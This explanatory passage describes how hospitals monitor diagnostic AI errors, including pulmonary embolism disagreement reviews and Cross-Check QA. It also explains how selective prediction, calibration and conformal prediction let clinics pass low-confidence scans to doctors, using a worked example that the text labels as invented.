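Once a tool is in daily use, hospitals can look for errors by checking the cases where the tool and the radiologist disagree. Between September 2021 and February 2023, the hospital group Northwell did this for software that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that radiologists, who could see the software's result, agreed with it in 98% of more than 30,000 patients. In the other 2%, the software was right 23% of the time.

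These figures imply about 600 disagreements. The radiologist was wrong in about 140 of them, or about one in 200 of all patients, despite already having the software's answer. The 98% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because it includes any clot that both the radiologist and the software missed.

Reviewing every disagreement takes a lot of work, so Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023) used a narrower trigger in *Cross-Check QA*. Their system ordered a second look at a CT scan only if the AI had reported a finding, the radiologist's report was negative and nobody had opened the AI's result. It raised 46 alerts among more than 111,000 scans, and 26 of them were real misses. However, the system cannot catch a finding that the radiologist saw flagged and wrongly dismissed, which is the error that disagreements at Northwell revealed.

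Neither of these tools was a VLM. Monitoring a VLM takes an extra step because someone must first turn its free text into findings that a program can compare. The hospital also has to repeat its checks whenever the developer updates the model.

### Answering only when confident

A clinic can let the model answer only the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a doctor, instead of looking for errors afterwards. Researchers call this selective prediction and measure it by coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and by the error rate among those answers. The second version of Radiology's Last Exam rewards the same behaviour by not penalising "I don't know".

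Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 120 wrong, while a doctor reading all of them would get 64 wrong. The clinic ranks the scans by the model's confidence and sets a cut-off. These figures are invented but follow the usual pattern, in which the model's errors cluster among the scans where its confidence is lowest, and those scans are also harder for the doctor.

| Coverage | Model's errors | Error rate on scans it answers | Scans the doctor reads | Doctor's errors | Total errors |
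|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 12.0% | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 80% | 50 | 6.3% | 200 | 30 | 80 |
| 60% | 20 | 3.3% | 400 | 46 | 66 |
| 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 600 | 56 | 64 |
| 0% | 0 | | 1,000 | 64 | 64 |

At 60% coverage, the doctor reads 400 scans instead of 1,000, and the total number of errors rises by only two. A model that is much worse than the doctor overall can still save the doctor most of the reading. Lowering the coverage further adds work and removes almost no errors. The calculation assumes that the doctor is as accurate on hard cases alone as when they are mixed with easy ones, which a reader study would have to confirm.

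A clinic can rely on a model's confidence only if it is a good guide to the model's errors. *Towards Evaluating Capabilities of Vision Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a plan by Ramessur, Thomas and colleagues for research at the University of Edinburgh and Moorfields, gives an example. If a model is 80% confident that each of a set of referrals is urgent, about 8 in 10 should be urgent. If only 5 in 10 are, the model is poorly calibrated, and a cut-off based on its confidence will let through many more errors than the clinic expects.

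Developers can estimate a model's confidence by prompting it to rate its certainty, using the probabilities it assigns to its words, or rephrasing the question several times and measuring how often the answer changes. A consistent answer may still be wrong. The models in *Mirage* confidently described images that nobody had supplied, and RetinaVLM-Specialist wrote confident reports on unreadable scans, so a clinic would need a separate check that a usable image is present.

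Conformal prediction, which Ramessur and colleagues also list, turns any confidence score into a set of possible answers with a known error rate. For example, the clinic takes 199 scans with known answers and, for each one, subtracts the model's probability for the right answer from 1. The 180th smallest result becomes the cut-off. If that is 0.85, the model's answer to a new scan includes every referral level with a probability of at least 0.15. A scan with probabilities of 0.60 for urgent, 0.35 for routine and 0.05 for no referral gets the set "urgent or routine" and goes to a doctor. A scan with 0.95 for no referral gets only that answer.

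The set contains the right answer for at least 90% of new patients, provided that they resemble the 199. The method does not change the model, so it works with commercial models that a hospital can reach only over the internet. But the 90% is an average over all patients. If 3% of patients are urgent cases, the method could miss all of them and still reach 90% overall, so a clinic would have to set a separate cut-off for urgent disease, using enough urgent cases to make it reliable. With the 29 in Southampton's referral set, the highest rate the method could guarantee is 29 in 30, or about 97%, and only by using the least confident of those 29 answers as the cut-off.
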